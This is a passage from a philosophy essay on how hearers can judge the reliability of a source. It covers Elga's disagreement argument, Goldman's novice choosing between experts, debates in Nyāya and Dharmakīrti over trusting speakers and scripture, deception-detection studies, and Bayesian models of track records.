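Banning every kind of circular check would also create a problem. Titelbaum cites James Van Cleve's argument that any theory that rules out bootstrapping is open to scepticism. Roxanne needs her eyes to read a dipstick, and Reid's argument about natural faculties applies to any test of her eyes. Still, testing one sense against another can give an unfavourable result. A straight stick looks bent in water but feels straight, so at least one of the two senses must be wrong about it. Such a test is circular if it is meant to vindicate the senses as a whole, but it is not a no-lose investigation.

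Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, objects to the common practice of favoring one's own opinion over that of an equally good adviser when the two disagree. He imagines two friends who initially consider each other equally good judges of horse races. They watch a long series of races, write down which horse they think won each one, and compare notes without ever learning the official results. Suppose that whenever they disagree, one of them is 70% confident that she is right. After a hundred disagreements, she will expect that her friend made about seventy of the mistakes and she made only thirty. She will conclude that she is the better judge, though her only evidence is that they disagreed. Elga thinks this is absurd, and concludes that she should have given her friend's opinion the same weight as her own.

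Elga's rule requires people to assess an adviser without using their own reasoning about the disputed question. This is easy in arithmetic, where people can judge a friend's training and past results without knowing the product in dispute. It is harder in Elga's example of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann already thinks Beth is wrong about related matters, such as whether human beings have souls, so even before considering abortion she doesn't regard Beth as an equal. Elga accepts this as a reason for Ann not to give Beth's opinion equal weight.

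Ann's low opinion of Beth meets the definition of weak separation, since it doesn't depend on who is right about abortion. But Ann has scored Beth against her own beliefs, which would give Ann a perfect score, and Beth can do the same to her. If the two had begun as equals on the whole group of questions, neither could draw any conclusion from such a score, according to Elga's racing argument. But they may never have had an opinion of each other that was independent of these questions. In that case, neither has a neutral record to use, and setting aside only the abortion question does little to make the assessment fair.

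### The novice and the two experts

Ann can at least score Beth against her own opinions. Goldman is mainly concerned with a novice who has to choose between two experts who contradict each other, on a subject where she has no opinions or none that she trusts. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use, only some of which require someone to check what the expert has said.

| Kind of evidence | What the novice considers | Does it require checking this expert's claims? |
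|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Whether the expert's premises are true and support her conclusion | Yes |
| | How well she answers her rival | No |
| Agreement | How many other experts take her side | No |
| Appraisals and credentials | What other experts think of her, and which qualifications she has | Yes, but the examiners do it |
| Interests and biases | Whether she stands to gain from her answer | No |
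| Track record | How often her earlier answers were right | Yes |

Goldman thinks that a track record may be a novice's best evidence, but checking the experts' earlier answers seems to require the knowledge she lacks. His solution is that a novice may be unable to assess a claim at one time but able to assess it later. Most people in 2000 could not have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there that day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, a person who has no idea how to repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair. A novice can therefore confirm that someone is an expert without becoming one.

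Luck may explain a good record if it is short. If 1,024 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, on average one of them will get all ten right, and the formula would give that person a reliability of 92%. Goldman points out that experts often face questions with far more than two possible answers. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and nobody is likely to find the right one repeatedly by guessing.

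The kinds of evidence marked "no" in the table need support from other evidence. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports on research funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% for research funded by drug companies. The gap is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, since companies may have funded studies of more promising drugs. Settling that would require knowing how well the drugs performed. Similarly, an expert who rebuts every point her rival makes probably knows more, but only if people who argue like that tend to be right. And if a thousand disciples repeat whatever their guru believes, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

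Goldman uses track records to support some of the other evidence. Once novices have confirmed that a few people are experts, they can infer that the people those experts train are probably competent too, and can give weight to what those experts say about their colleagues. A few checks can therefore help novices judge many other people, though the inference weakens with each further step from the experts they checked, because some experts teach badly or pass students too easily. Many novices still lack the records they need. Goldman notes that a juror in a civil trial cannot find out how often each expert witness has been right before, so she has to decide from their qualifications, who is paying them, and how they answer questions in court.

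## Judging competence and honesty from the speaker

If a juror could tell from an expert witness's manner, training and fees that he knows his subject and wants to tell the truth, she could believe him without checking any of his claims. This would be strong separation. Indian philosophers described in some detail what a hearer would have to know about such a speaker, and Dharmakīrti then argued that ordinary people cannot know it.

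### Trustworthiness as a premise

Vātsyāyana required an āpta to have direct knowledge and the wish to convey it faithfully. Eltschinger (2007), in *La doctrine métareligieuse de Dharmakīrti*, notes that he also mentioned compassion, as many other Indian authors did, and that almost every description of an āpta includes freedom from moral faults. One old medical compendium says that such people have lost all fear, desire, hatred, greed, delusion and pride. A speaker who knows the matter isn't mistaken about it, and one without greed or fear has little reason to lie. Compassion gives him a reason to speak.

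Nyāya requires only that the speaker have these traits. Dignāga thought the hearer also has to know that the speaker has them, because she uses his trustworthiness as evidence that what he says is true. Dignāga makes this point in half a verse of his main work, the *Pramāṇasamuccaya* (2.5ab), which says roughly that a trustworthy person's words count as inference because they are similar in being reliable.

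Dignāga did not specify what they are similar to. According to Picascia, an opponent had objected that a person can infer fire from smoke because she has seen the two together, but nobody who hears about heaven has ever seen it, so the word may give a hearer only an idea in her own mind. In *Dignāga on air or how to get hold of supersensible objects*, Krasser (2013) reads Dignāga as replying that trustworthy people are as reliable about things nobody can check as they are about things hearers can check. Krasser finds support in Dharmakīrti and his commentators, and in a remark by Vātsyāyana. Eltschinger is more cautious because Dignāga's explanation of the verse is very obscure. He thinks Dignāga seems to mean that a trustworthy speaker has perceived what he talks about, and that this idea may belong to the Vaiśeṣika school rather than to Dignāga.

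If Krasser is right, Dignāga's hearer learns that the speaker is trustworthy by checking some of his claims, so her inference provides only weak separation. On Eltschinger's reading, she seems not to need a track record, but she does need to know that the speaker has seen heaven. If she knows this only because he told her, her reasoning is circular, because it already assumes that she can rely on his word.

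### Dharmakīrti's attack

Dharmakīrti was Dignāga's most famous commentator, but he rejected the inference from trustworthiness. His argument has five steps:

1. People speak truthfully or deceitfully because of mental qualities, such as compassion or greed.
2. Nobody can perceive another person's mental qualities.
3. A hearer would therefore have to infer them from the speaker's words and actions.
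4. People can speak and act as they choose, from many different motives, so the same behaviour can come from good qualities or bad ones.
5. The hearer therefore can't establish from a speaker's behaviour that he is trustworthy.

The third and fourth steps depend on a strict theory of inference. Hayes, in *Whose experience validates what for Dharmakīrti?*, explains that for Dharmakīrti one thing is a sign of another only if it never occurs without it, which happens in two ways. Smoke is a sign of fire because fire causes it. Being an oak is a sign of being a tree because whatever makes something an oak also makes it a tree. The hearer can't use the second kind of sign, because she would already have to know the speaker's mental nature, which is what she is trying to find out. So she has to treat his behaviour as an effect of his character, as smoke is an effect of fire. But a greedy man can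 behave generously. Dharmakīrti's commentators add that passionate people present themselves as calm, and that calm people sometimes present themselves as passionate. A hearer who goes by appearances may therefore accept a dishonest speaker or reject an honest one.

The argument is about what another mind is like, not whether it exists. Dharmakīrti argued elsewhere that people can infer from behaviour that other minds exist, and Eltschinger sees no contradiction between the two positions.

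A defender of Dignāga could reply that the hearer doesn't have to judge the speaker's character by his manner, because she can remember how often he has told the truth. Dharmakīrti answered that people who are trustworthy in some situations go wrong in others, and that a person's statements have no necessary connection to the truth.

Dharmakīrti says in the verse that opens this part of his discussion (translated in Eltschinger's *Traduction française annotée de PVSV 107,14–141,17*) that words have no necessary connection with things and indicate only what the speaker intends to say. When a stranger tells a tourist that her hotel is three blocks away, she can infer that he means to say so, even if he is lying, because a liar also means to say what he says. To infer that the hotel is actually there, she would still have to establish his sincerity and competence.

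Hayes shows that a Buddhist reading the words of the Buddha faces the same gaps. She has to work out what he believed, then establish that he stated his beliefs sincerely and that they were correct. Establishing that they were correct requires some means of verification independent of confidence in the Buddha's wisdom.

### Recognising someone who knows more

Kumārila made a related objection about competence to Buddhists who held that the Buddha was omniscient. He asked how anyone alive at the time could have known this, since people who did not know what the Buddha knew could not tell that he knew it. Only another omniscient person could have recognised him, and a third would have been needed to recognise that person, so the Buddhists would have to suppose that there were many omniscient people. Kumārila did not think it helped that a tradition had handed down the belief, since only some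 people accept the tradition and nobody at its beginning could have found out whether the Buddha was omniscient. He concluded that anyone who can't recognise the teacher as omniscient has no more reason to accept the teacher's word than anybody else's.

The objection works well against omniscience. Suppose a source answers 1,000 questions correctly. A source that is right 99.9% of the time would do equally well in about 37% of such tests, since 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.37. No record of ordinary length can distinguish an omniscient source from one that is very occasionally wrong. But the same record is excellent evidence of very high reliability, so people can still recognise someone who merely knows much more than they do, despite Kumārila's argument, provided they can check some of the results, as Goldman's novice can with a repaired air conditioner.

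Dharmakīrti's own answer was that a person who wants to end suffering needs a teacher who knows what causes it and how to stop it. The teacher doesn't need to be omniscient, or to know, for example, how many insects there are in the world. If seeing a long way were enough to make someone an authority, Dharmakīrti said, people should worship vultures. Later Buddhist logicians formally distinguished knowing everything from knowing everything that matters for liberation. If only the second is required, the hearer has less to establish, but she still has to find out whether the teacher knows the way to liberation.

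Another Buddhist argument inferred exceptional knowledge from its results. Dharmakīrti held that some spells work, for instance in neutralising poison, and that ordinary perception and inference can't distinguish effective spells from useless ones. He concluded that somebody must have been able to perceive what ordinary people can't. The eighth-century Buddhist Śāntarakṣita has a parallel passage. Few modern readers will accept the premise about spells, but the reasoning is sound in form. However, it depends on checking that a spell worked, so it doesn't judge the speaker from his person alone. Dharmakīrti also conceded that members of other religions can perceive hidden things, since they have effective spells too, so he could not make this ability the mark of a religious authority.

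According to Eltschinger, Śāntarakṣita's commentator Kamalaśīla accepted that people with ordinary perception can't establish that an exceptional person composed a scripture, and so can't be certain when they follow it. Like Dharmakīrti, he still thought it rational for them to follow a scripture that nothing contradicts.

### Unknowable or only uncertain

Dharmakīrti did not deny that trustworthy people exist. He thought that moral faults grow or shrink depending on how strongly something opposes them, so a person might remove them altogether by long practice. But he said that such a person is *durbodha*, or hard to recognise. Picascia cites the scholar John Dunne's comment that the Sanskrit prefix *dur-* is stronger than "difficult" but weaker than "impossible". The commentators took the word to mean that ordinary people can't recognise such a person, though someone able to read minds could.

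The five steps do show that behaviour never proves honesty, if proof requires a sign that never occurs without the thing it indicates. Behaviour can still be evidence. What matters is whether an honest speaker is more likely than a dishonest one to behave in the way the hearer observes. In the form of Bayes' theorem that uses odds,

odds of honesty after watching = odds before × P(behaviour | honest) / P(behaviour | dishonest).

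Suppose the hearer thinks that 80% of strangers are honest, or odds of 4 to 1. If 90% of honest speakers and 60% of dishonest ones seem calm, a calm manner raises the odds to 6 to 1, or about 86%. Calmness fails Dharmakīrti's standard for a sign, since most dishonest speakers seem calm too, but the hearer is right to give it some weight.

His fourth step still explains why such signs tend to be weak. Liars who know that hearers look for calmness will practise it, and as the 60% approaches 90%, the hearer learns less from it. Past good behaviour can be weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose half of a lender's customers are honest, and the rest repay three small loans only so that they can disappear with a larger fourth one. After three repayments, the lender should still think a customer 50% likely to be a cheat, because both kinds of customer repay the first three loans.

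Whether listeners can recognize trustworthiness from a speaker's manner therefore depends on how well speakers can fake it, and an argument about mental qualities can't settle how well they can.

### What hearers can tell by watching

Elizabeth Fricker depends on a favourable answer, since her tourist has to be "continually evaluating" the stranger as he speaks. Other philosophers have been more specific about what hearers notice. *Deception detection research* quotes Jennifer Lackey, who counts nervousness, confused behaviour and a lack of eye contact as signs of an unreliable speaker. It also quotes Miranda Fricker, who thinks a hearer can reasonably distrust a speaker who looks away and pauses as if to work out his story.

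In many psychology experiments, some people lie and others tell the truth, and judges who watch or listen to them try to say which is which. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no special training or equipment. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They correctly classified 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies. They did better with lies they could hear than with lies they could only see, and speakers who badly wanted to be believed tended to look deceptive.

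These rates imply that watching people helps very little when most of them are honest. Suppose a hearer with the average judge's abilities hears 1,000 statements, 900 honest and 100 lies.

| Hearer's judgement | Honest statements | Lies | Total | Share that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 549 | 53 | 602 | 91% |
| Lie | 351 | 47 | 398 | 88% |
| All statements | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 90% |

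The statements she rejects are nearly as likely to be honest as the ones she accepts. Of all the statements, she judges 596 correctly, whereas someone who believed everybody would be right about 900. At these rates, judging each speaker is more accurate than believing everyone only if fewer than about 55% of statements are honest. Outside the laboratory, a listener would probably suspect fewer people and so reject fewer honest statements, but her evidence would be just as weak.

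In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (2011), a set of four meta-analyses, Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond found that people detect lies badly mainly because liars and honest people behave so similarly. The behaviour that made judges suspicious largely matched the behaviour that does go with lying, so looking for the wrong signs was not the main reason they failed. Eye contact had only a small effect on whom the judges suspected, while impressions of incompetence and ambivalence had much larger effects. Dharmakīrti made a similar point about mixed signs, although he argued from the freedom of the will rather than from data.

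Two philosophers have set out the consequences for Fricker's theory. Shieber (2012) argues in *Against Credibility* that evidence about how speakers and hearers actually interact makes it untenable to require hearers to monitor credibility. Michaelian (2012) concludes in *(Social) Metacognition and (Self-)Trust* that monitoring other people plays no significant part in making testimony reliable, and that people have more need to monitor their own memories.

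Fricker has a partial defence, because the hearer in her account also uses background knowledge, which the experiments usually withhold. The judges typically faced strangers and had little chance to question them. A woman who knows her brother's finances may recognise a lie about them that a stranger would miss. In 2002, Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked 202 people to recall a lie they had discovered. Most had found out from other people or from physical evidence, often days or weeks later. People can therefore detect lies, but these people did so largely by learning the facts, which doesn't help a hearer who wants to judge the speaker before knowing the facts.

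Even a perfect lie detector wouldn't measure a speaker's competence, because someone who believes a false rumour isn't lying when he repeats it.

### Credentials and interests

Credentials are harder to fake than a manner of speaking because the speaker doesn't produce them by himself. A liar can easily keep his voice steady, but a medical degree takes years to earn. If he falsely claimed to have one, he would need to forge a document or hope that nobody asks the university.

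How much a credential tells a hearer depends on who can get it. If 90% of competent candidates pass an examination and 20% of incompetent ones do, and half of the candidates are competent, then a person who has passed is competent with probability

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82.

A hearer can use a credential to judge a speaker's competence without checking anything the speaker has said. But she is relying on the examiners' checks, which are only as good as the body of knowledge they test. A diploma in astrology may be as hard to forge or earn as one in medicine, but it shows that the holder has mastered astrology, not that his predictions are true. A credential is also weak evidence of sincerity, except where a profession expels members it catches lying.

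Whether a claim serves the speaker's interests is evidence about the speaker's sincerity. Suppose that half of the mechanics in a town are honest and tell 50% of their customers that the car needs no repair. The other half invent faults and tell only 10% that no repair is needed. A customer who hears "no repair needed" can be 83% confident that her mechanic is honest, while one who hears that her car needs work can be only 36% confident. The customers need to know which answer earns the mechanic money, but they don't need to know anything about cars. The figures for the whole town, however, must come from someone who did inspect the cars. A dishonest mechanic could imitate an honest one by turning work away, but he would lose a fee each time.

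This kind of evidence is weaker when a speaker's interests are hidden, or when he wants something other than money. An unpaid witness may be protecting a friend or a theory he has defended for years. To rule this out, the hearer would have to know what the witness wants, which is one of the mental qualities that Dharmakīrti said nobody can perceive.

Yet elsewhere in the same work, Dharmakīrti himself uses evidence about interests, arguing that the Buddha had nothing to gain by teaching falsehoods and that he taught out of compassion. If no ordinary person can establish that anyone is compassionate, it is hard to see how Dharmakīrti could have known this. Eltschinger explains that other schools derived a scripture's authority from its author's character, whereas Dharmakīrti examined the text first and derived the author's authority from it. Buddhists had long given similar advice for interpreting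 their own scriptures: rely on the teaching and not on the person. According to one text, a student should examine a point by reasoning rather than accept it because a respected elder, or even the Buddha, taught it.

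## From claims that can be checked to claims that cannot

A courtier's diary gives the dates of battles and the price of grain, and a historian finds that both match other records. The diary also describes a private conversation with the king that nobody else wrote down. If the historian believes this account because the courtier was right about the battles and the grain, she is treating his accuracy on claims she can check as evidence of his accuracy on one she can't.

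His competence and his honesty may both differ between dates and prices, on the one hand, and conversations with the king, on the other. He needed only a calendar to date a battle, but he had to remember what the king said. He had no reason to lie about the price of grain, but he may have exaggerated how much the king confided in him. The historian can't settle this by counting how often he was right, because none of the conversations has been checked.

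Indian philosophers had a more extreme form of the same problem. Another diary might one day confirm the conversation, but they wanted to know whether scriptures were right about heaven, rebirth and the results of rituals.

### The argument from medicine

Nyāya's answer appears in *Nyāyasūtra* 2.1.68 (2.1.69 in some editions), which compares the Veda with spells and medical texts. Vātsyāyana's explanation amounts to four steps:

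1. People who follow the medical texts get the promised results, and people who use the spells are safe from poison.
2. The teachers of these texts and spells were therefore trustworthy: competent, sincere and compassionate.
3. The same seers taught the rest of the Veda.
4. The rest of the Veda is therefore reliable too, even about things that nobody can observe.

The third step is the claim that the same people taught the medicine and the rituals. If different people had taught them, the cures would not be evidence for the rituals.

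Mīmāṃsā philosophers rejected this step because they thought nobody had composed the Veda. They held that it was valid because it was eternal. Vātsyāyana replied that if eternity made words true, and ordinary words were also eternal, nobody could say anything false.

A more general objection applies even if the seers did teach both. As *पौरुषेयत्वे नैयायिकाः*, a short account of Nyāya views on the Veda's authorship, puts it, an author's reliability about one thing does not prove his reliability about anything else. A man who can cure a fever, for example, may know nothing about heaven.

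### Why a perfect record may not be enough

A simple model shows how much damage this objection does. Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions, some checkable and some not. Let *r* be its reliability on the checkable ones, and let *t* be the probability that this reliability carries over to the others. If it doesn't carry over, the source merely guesses and is right half the time. Then

P(right on an uncheckable question) = *tr* + (1 − *t*)/2.

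If *t* is 50% and the source is always right on checkable questions, this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. No record on the checkable questions can raise it further. The table below uses the earlier formula for expected reliability, (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and assumes every checked claim was true.

| Number of checked claims | Expected reliability on checkable questions | Expected reliability on uncheckable questions |
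|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.7% | 70.8% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 74.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | just under 75% |

More cures can't raise the ceiling, because a seer who knew about heaven and one who only guessed could have the same record of cures. That record is equally probable in both cases, so under Bayes' theorem *t* stays at 50%.

The 75% figure is also a high estimate, because it is based on a guess having an even chance of being right. If there were ten equally likely accounts of what happens after death, a guesser would be right only 10% of the time, and the ceiling would fall to 55%.

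A check on the other kind of question would help much more. Suppose a source with a perfect record on checkable matters answers a yes-or-no question that nobody can check yet, and someone later confirms the answer. A source whose reliability carries over was certain to be right, while a guesser had a 50% chance. The probability that reliability carries over therefore rises from 50% to 67%, and the probability that the next such answer is right rises from 75% to 83%. After five confirmed answers, the probability that the next one is right is about 98%, a larger increase than a thousand cures would produce.

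Vātsyāyana offered something close to such a check. He pointed out that the ritual part of the Veda also contains promises about visible things, for example that a man who wants a village can get one by performing a certain sacrifice. If people who perform it do acquire villages, the ritual texts have some successes of their own. This would be better evidence than the cures, because it comes from the part of the Veda in dispute. But a man can acquire a village for many reasons, and acquiring one is still very different from reaching heaven.

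### Two Nyāya repairs

Later Nyāya philosophers tried to strengthen the connection between medicine and the unseen. According to *पौरुषेयत्वे नैयायिकाः*, they tended to equate reliability with omniscience. The medicine's success would then show that the seers had extraordinary knowledge, and people who knew so much about medicine could know about everything else.

If the seers were omniscient, their competence would carry over to claims that cannot be checked. But their cures are evidence of omniscience only if omniscient seers would be more likely to produce them than ordinary good doctors would. Doctors can find out by trial and error which herbs bring down a fever. If the cures are equally likely either way, a hearer who gave omniscience a 1% chance before seeing them should still give it 1% afterward. To raise that estimate, she would need to see a cure that no ordinary person could have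 discovered. That may be why Indian philosophers found spells so useful, since Dharmakīrti, for one, thought that ordinary people could not tell which ones worked.

Jayanta changed the argument. He held that human authors such as Caraka had written the medical texts, whereas God had composed the Veda, so he gave up Vātsyāyana's claim that the same people had taught both. In his version, medicine is only an example of the general rule that whatever has a reliable author is reliable. The rule also applies to the Veda because its author, God, is reliable.

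This version doesn't assume that a man skilled at treating fevers also knows about heaven, but the medical successes are no longer evidence about the author of the Veda. They support only the general rule, which hardly needs support because it follows from the Nyāya definition of a trustworthy speaker. The argument now depends on whether God composed the Veda. Shah's *Indian Logic Part 03* reports Jayanta's view that God knows everything, teaches some things himself, and out of compassion has sages such as the lawgiver Manu teach others. Someone who already accepts this view doesn't need the medical evidence, which gives a doubter no reason to accept it.

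### What Dharmakīrti allowed scripture to settle

Payne points out in *The authority of the Buddha* that the Buddhist epistemologists could not simply replace the Veda with the Buddha as an authority, because they had denied that anyone's word is an independent means of knowledge. Any authority the Buddha had would have to come from perception and inference.

Dharmakīrti first limited the questions on which anyone may appeal to scripture. Tillemans explains in *Scripture, Logic, Language* that Dharmakīrti divided the objects of knowledge into three kinds.

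| Kind of object | Examples | How ordinary people can know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptible | Colours, vases | By perceiving it |
| Imperceptible but inferable | Impermanence, the absence of a self | By inferring it from other facts |
| Radically inaccessible | Heavens, the detailed workings of karma | By neither method, which leaves only scripture |

Scripture is an acceptable ground only for claims about objects of the last kind. Philosophers of Mīmāṃsā and of Sāṃkhya, another rival school, quoted scripture when arguing about whether sound is permanent. Dharmakīrti thought this was a mistake, whichever scripture they quoted, because ordinary reasoning can settle that question.

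He also thought that many texts were not worth testing. In the *Pramāṇavārttika*, his main work, he requires a text to be coherent, to recommend something people can do, and to serve a human purpose (1.214). His own commentary, which Eltschinger translates in *Traduction française annotée de PVSV 107,14–141,17*, gives an example of each failure. A list such as "ten pomegranates, six cakes, a bowl" is incoherent. Nobody can follow advice to cure snakebite by wearing the jewel from the hood of the mythical serpent Takṣaka, because the jewel is unobtainable. A treatise on the teeth of crows serves no human purpose.

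A text that meets these conditions must then pass three tests (1.215):

1. Perception does not contradict it.
2. Ordinary inference, which relies on facts and not on scripture, does not contradict it.
3. Conclusions that rest on the scripture itself do not contradict it.

Dharmakīrti illustrates the last test with a text that traces wrongdoing to greed, hatred and delusion. Such a text should not then recommend bathing in a sacred river to remove wrongdoing, since bathing does not remove greed.

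Dharmakīrti's test requires more than avoiding contradiction, which a text could do by making no checkable claims. Things that the text treats as perceptible must really be perceptible, and things that it treats as inferable must really be inferable. Tillemans therefore reads the argument as essentially inductive: the scripture has proved trustworthy about perceptible and inferable things, so a reader should also judge it trustworthy about radically inaccessible ones (1.216).

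### The argument from the four noble truths

Dharmakīrti offers a second version in the next verse (1.217). The Buddha's main teaching was the four noble truths: that life involves suffering, that suffering has a cause, that it can end, and that there is a path to ending it. Dharmakīrti thought reasoning could establish all four. He argues that since the Buddha was right on the main point, we can legitimately infer that he was right about other things too.

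Dharmakīrti's argument looks very similar to the argument from medicine, and Tillemans once described the two as not significantly different. Franco, in *Two Circles or Parallel Lines?*, disagrees. He considers it invalid to infer trustworthiness on one matter from trustworthiness on another alone, and notes that two Tibetan commentators also rejected this inference. In his view, Dharmakīrti improves on it in two ways. Dharmakīrti argues only from the main part of a teaching to its secondary parts. He also appeals to the speaker's motives, since a teacher who has told people the truth about what matters most has nothing to gain by deceiving them about the rest.

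The second difference is smaller than Franco suggests, because Vātsyāyana's seers were also compassionate. The first difference is real, but it helps mainly to establish sincerity, since someone who wanted to deceive his followers would probably have done so on the main point. It helps less to establish competence, because the less important question may be the harder one. A doctor who understands her patient's heart disease perfectly may have no idea what the patient's great-grandfather died of, even though only the heart disease threatens the patient's life.

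### Āryadeva's verse and its reverse

Āryadeva, an earlier Buddhist philosopher, used a similar argument in his *Catuḥśataka* (verse 280). The sixth-century commentator Dharmapāla presents the verse as an answer to a rival who complains that Buddhist scriptures are full of miracles that nobody could believe. Āryadeva advises anyone who doubts what the Buddha taught about inaccessible things to consider emptiness, the doctrine that nothing has a fixed nature of its own. Reasoning can confirm that the Buddha was right about emptiness, and this should give the doubter confidence in the rest.

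Tibetan scholars from Tsong kha pa (1357–1419) onward noticed how closely this resembles Dharmakīrti's argument from the four noble truths. Tillemans thinks that Dharmakīrti may have known the verse through Dharmapāla's commentary, though no one can prove it.

In the following verse, Āryadeva turns the argument against other schools. He reasons that because their teachers were wrong about things people can examine by reasoning, they must also be wrong about things people can't. Dharmapāla supports this with a long attack on the Vaiśeṣika list of basic categories and on the Sāṃkhya theory that everything develops from a primordial nature with three qualities.

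Tillemans calls Āryadeva's reverse argument "a kind of contraposed version" of the original, but it isn't strictly the contrapositive. The contrapositive of "if he is right about checkable things, he is right about uncheckable ones" is "if he is wrong about uncheckable things, he is wrong about checkable ones". Āryadeva starts from errors about *checkable* things, so his argument needs support of its own.

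The reverse argument, which moves from a teacher's errors on checkable matters to doubt about his other claims, has some force. If success on checkable matters makes him more credible about heaven, failure must make him less credible. Otherwise the test could only count in his favor, like Roxanne's test of her fuel gauge. Dharmapāla adds that inaccessible things are harder to understand than those open to reasoning. A student who can't add probably can't do calculus, but a student who can add may still be unable to do it. If Dharmapāla is right about the difficulty, failure on the easier questions is stronger evidence than success on them, and the reverse argument is better than the one Buddhists used for their own scripture.

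A source that is wrong about one thing is not necessarily wrong about another. A healer with a false theory of disease may have effective remedies, and even a guesser is sometimes right.

The schools also disagreed about which of the checkable claims were true. Dharmakīrti counts it in favour of Buddhist scripture that it does not treat substances and universals as perceptible, or the self as something people can infer. Vaiśeṣika philosophers thought that people perceive substances, and Nyāya philosophers thought that people can infer a self, so members of either school would count the same teachings as mistakes. Both sides can therefore set aside the disputed claims about heaven and still reach opposite verdicts on the Buddha, much as Ann and Beth did on each other when they set aside only the question of abortion.

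### The charge of circularity

Some scholars have accused Dharmakīrti of circular reasoning, of using the Buddha's teaching to confirm itself. According to Richard Hayes, Dharmakīrti holds that Buddhists can trust the Buddha because he taught the four noble truths and other Buddhist doctrines. Franco takes the complaint to be that Buddhists in turn believe those doctrines because the Buddha taught them.

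Franco answers that Dharmakīrti nowhere asks anyone to believe the four noble truths on the Buddha's word. He reconstructs the argument in five steps:

1. Perception and inference establish the four noble truths, without any appeal to the Buddha's authority.
2. Because the Buddha taught these truths, he must have known them.
3. Because he knew them and taught them, he must have been compassionate.
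4. Because he was both knowledgeable and compassionate, he was trustworthy.
5. Because he was trustworthy, the parts of his teaching that nobody can check are also true.

The argument goes from one part of the teaching to the teacher, and then to another part of the teaching, so it isn't circular. It would be circular only if people had to accept or reject the whole teaching at once.

Hayes also objected that Dharmakīrti shows the Buddha's honesty by appealing to his career over many lives, which people know about only from Buddhist scripture. Franco replies that Dharmakīrti infers the Buddha's compassion from his teaching of the four noble truths and doesn't need stories about past lives.

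This answers the charge of circularity, but the third step still looks weak. A man could discover how to end suffering and teach it for fame, or because he enjoyed having followers. Dharmakīrti himself argued that words and actions never establish a person's motives.

Tilmann Vetter and Masatoshi Nagatomi described a different circle, in which perception and inference prove the Buddha's authority and his authority guarantees perception and inference. This circle would be more serious, because a person would have no way to begin. Franco thinks the charge of circularity can only come from one verse, in which Dharmakīrti says that Dignāga praised the Buddha for the validity of his teaching, to establish from it the true nature of the means of knowledge. In context, Franco argues, Dharmakīrti means that the Buddha used perception and inference, not that they work because he approved of them.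 Critics had called Dignāga's logic a foreign science borrowed from Nyāya, so Dharmakīrti had a reason to show that the Buddha had reasoned in the same way. None of the four commentaries Franco quotes interprets the verse as circular.

### An inference without certainty

In Dharmakīrti's theory of inference, something counts as a sign only if it never occurs without the thing it indicates. A teacher can be right about suffering and wrong about heaven, so being right about suffering is not a sign of being right about heaven.

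After presenting both versions of the argument, Dharmakīrti admits that an inference from scripture is not infallible, because words have no necessary connection with things. He offers it to people who have to act without knowing. For example, someone deciding whether to harm an enemy may care whether doing so will lead to hell. Dharmakīrti thinks that if she is going to rely on a scripture at all, it should be one that has passed the tests. He adds that once ordinary people have found a source reliable on what they can observe, they mostly trust it on the rest.

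The commentators quoted in Eltschinger's notes go further. Karṇakagomin says the argument counts as an inference only from the point of view of someone who wants to act, and that in reality it is not one. Manorathanandin agrees. Karṇakagomin also considers the objection that the Buddha, even with a good motive, might have said something false about inaccessible things out of ignorance. Śākyabuddhi, another commentator, concedes a similar objection and answers only that the argument is meant to guide people who have to act.

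Among modern scholars, Tillemans treats the argument as a genuine inference, though a special and indirect one, because it generalises from what perception and ordinary inference have already confirmed. Krasser finds much the same generalisation in Dignāga's half-verse. Both descriptions are consistent with Dharmakīrti's admission if "inference" can include a generalisation that might fail.

In explaining the argument from the four noble truths, Dharmakīrti says that accepting the Buddha's word on inaccessible matters is not deceptive, partly because of *anuparodha*, roughly "non-obstruction". Eltschinger sees two possible meanings. One, which is Śākyabuddhi's explanation, is that accepting the Buddha's word does no harm to a person's pursuit of liberation. The other, adopted by Karṇakagomin and by John Dunne in his translation, is that no other means of knowledge contradicts it. Neither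 meaning would show that the Buddha's word is true, since a false belief about heaven could be both harmless to that pursuit and uncontradicted.

Probability makes it clearer what Dharmakīrti can claim. In the simple model, with *t* at 50%, a scripture with a perfect checkable record is 75% likely to be right on an uncheckable question with two possible answers. A scripture that is right on 60% of checkable questions is 55% likely to be right on the same question. The first is the better guide, as he says, and remains so as long as *t* is above zero. By the earlier rule for acting under risk, a person with 75% confidence should act if she stands to lose less than three times what she stands to gain.

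But nobody has scored a source on its claims about heaven, so no record supports the 50%. She could just as well have chosen 5%, which would lower the 75% to 52.5%. The comparison also fails if two scriptures pass every test but disagree about which acts lead to heaven.

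## When the claim itself changes the estimate of its source

Someone choosing between two scriptures has no record of either one's accuracy about heaven, but she may find one account of heaven less likely than the other. People are often in this position with ordinary claims. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that her firm will move to another city, and a new colleague she knows almost nothing about tells her that it will. She can't check this, but she could reasonably think the move more likely than before and also wonder whether he knows what he is talking about.

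Her doubt about her colleague makes it harder to judge a source apart from what it says. Weak separation requires only that she judge him without first *deciding* whether the firm will move, and she hasn't decided. Yet his claim has lowered her opinion of him only because it was unlikely. Bayes' theorem supports her reaction, which suggests that she can keep the two judgements fully apart only until he makes the claim.

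### One report and two estimates

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a well-known model of this situation in 2003. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares it with its main rival. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source is either perfect, meaning it always reports the truth, or a guesser, meaning it says "yes" at a fixed rate whether or not the claim is true. The hearer doesn't know which kind she is dealing with, and her trust in the source is the probability she gives to its being perfect.

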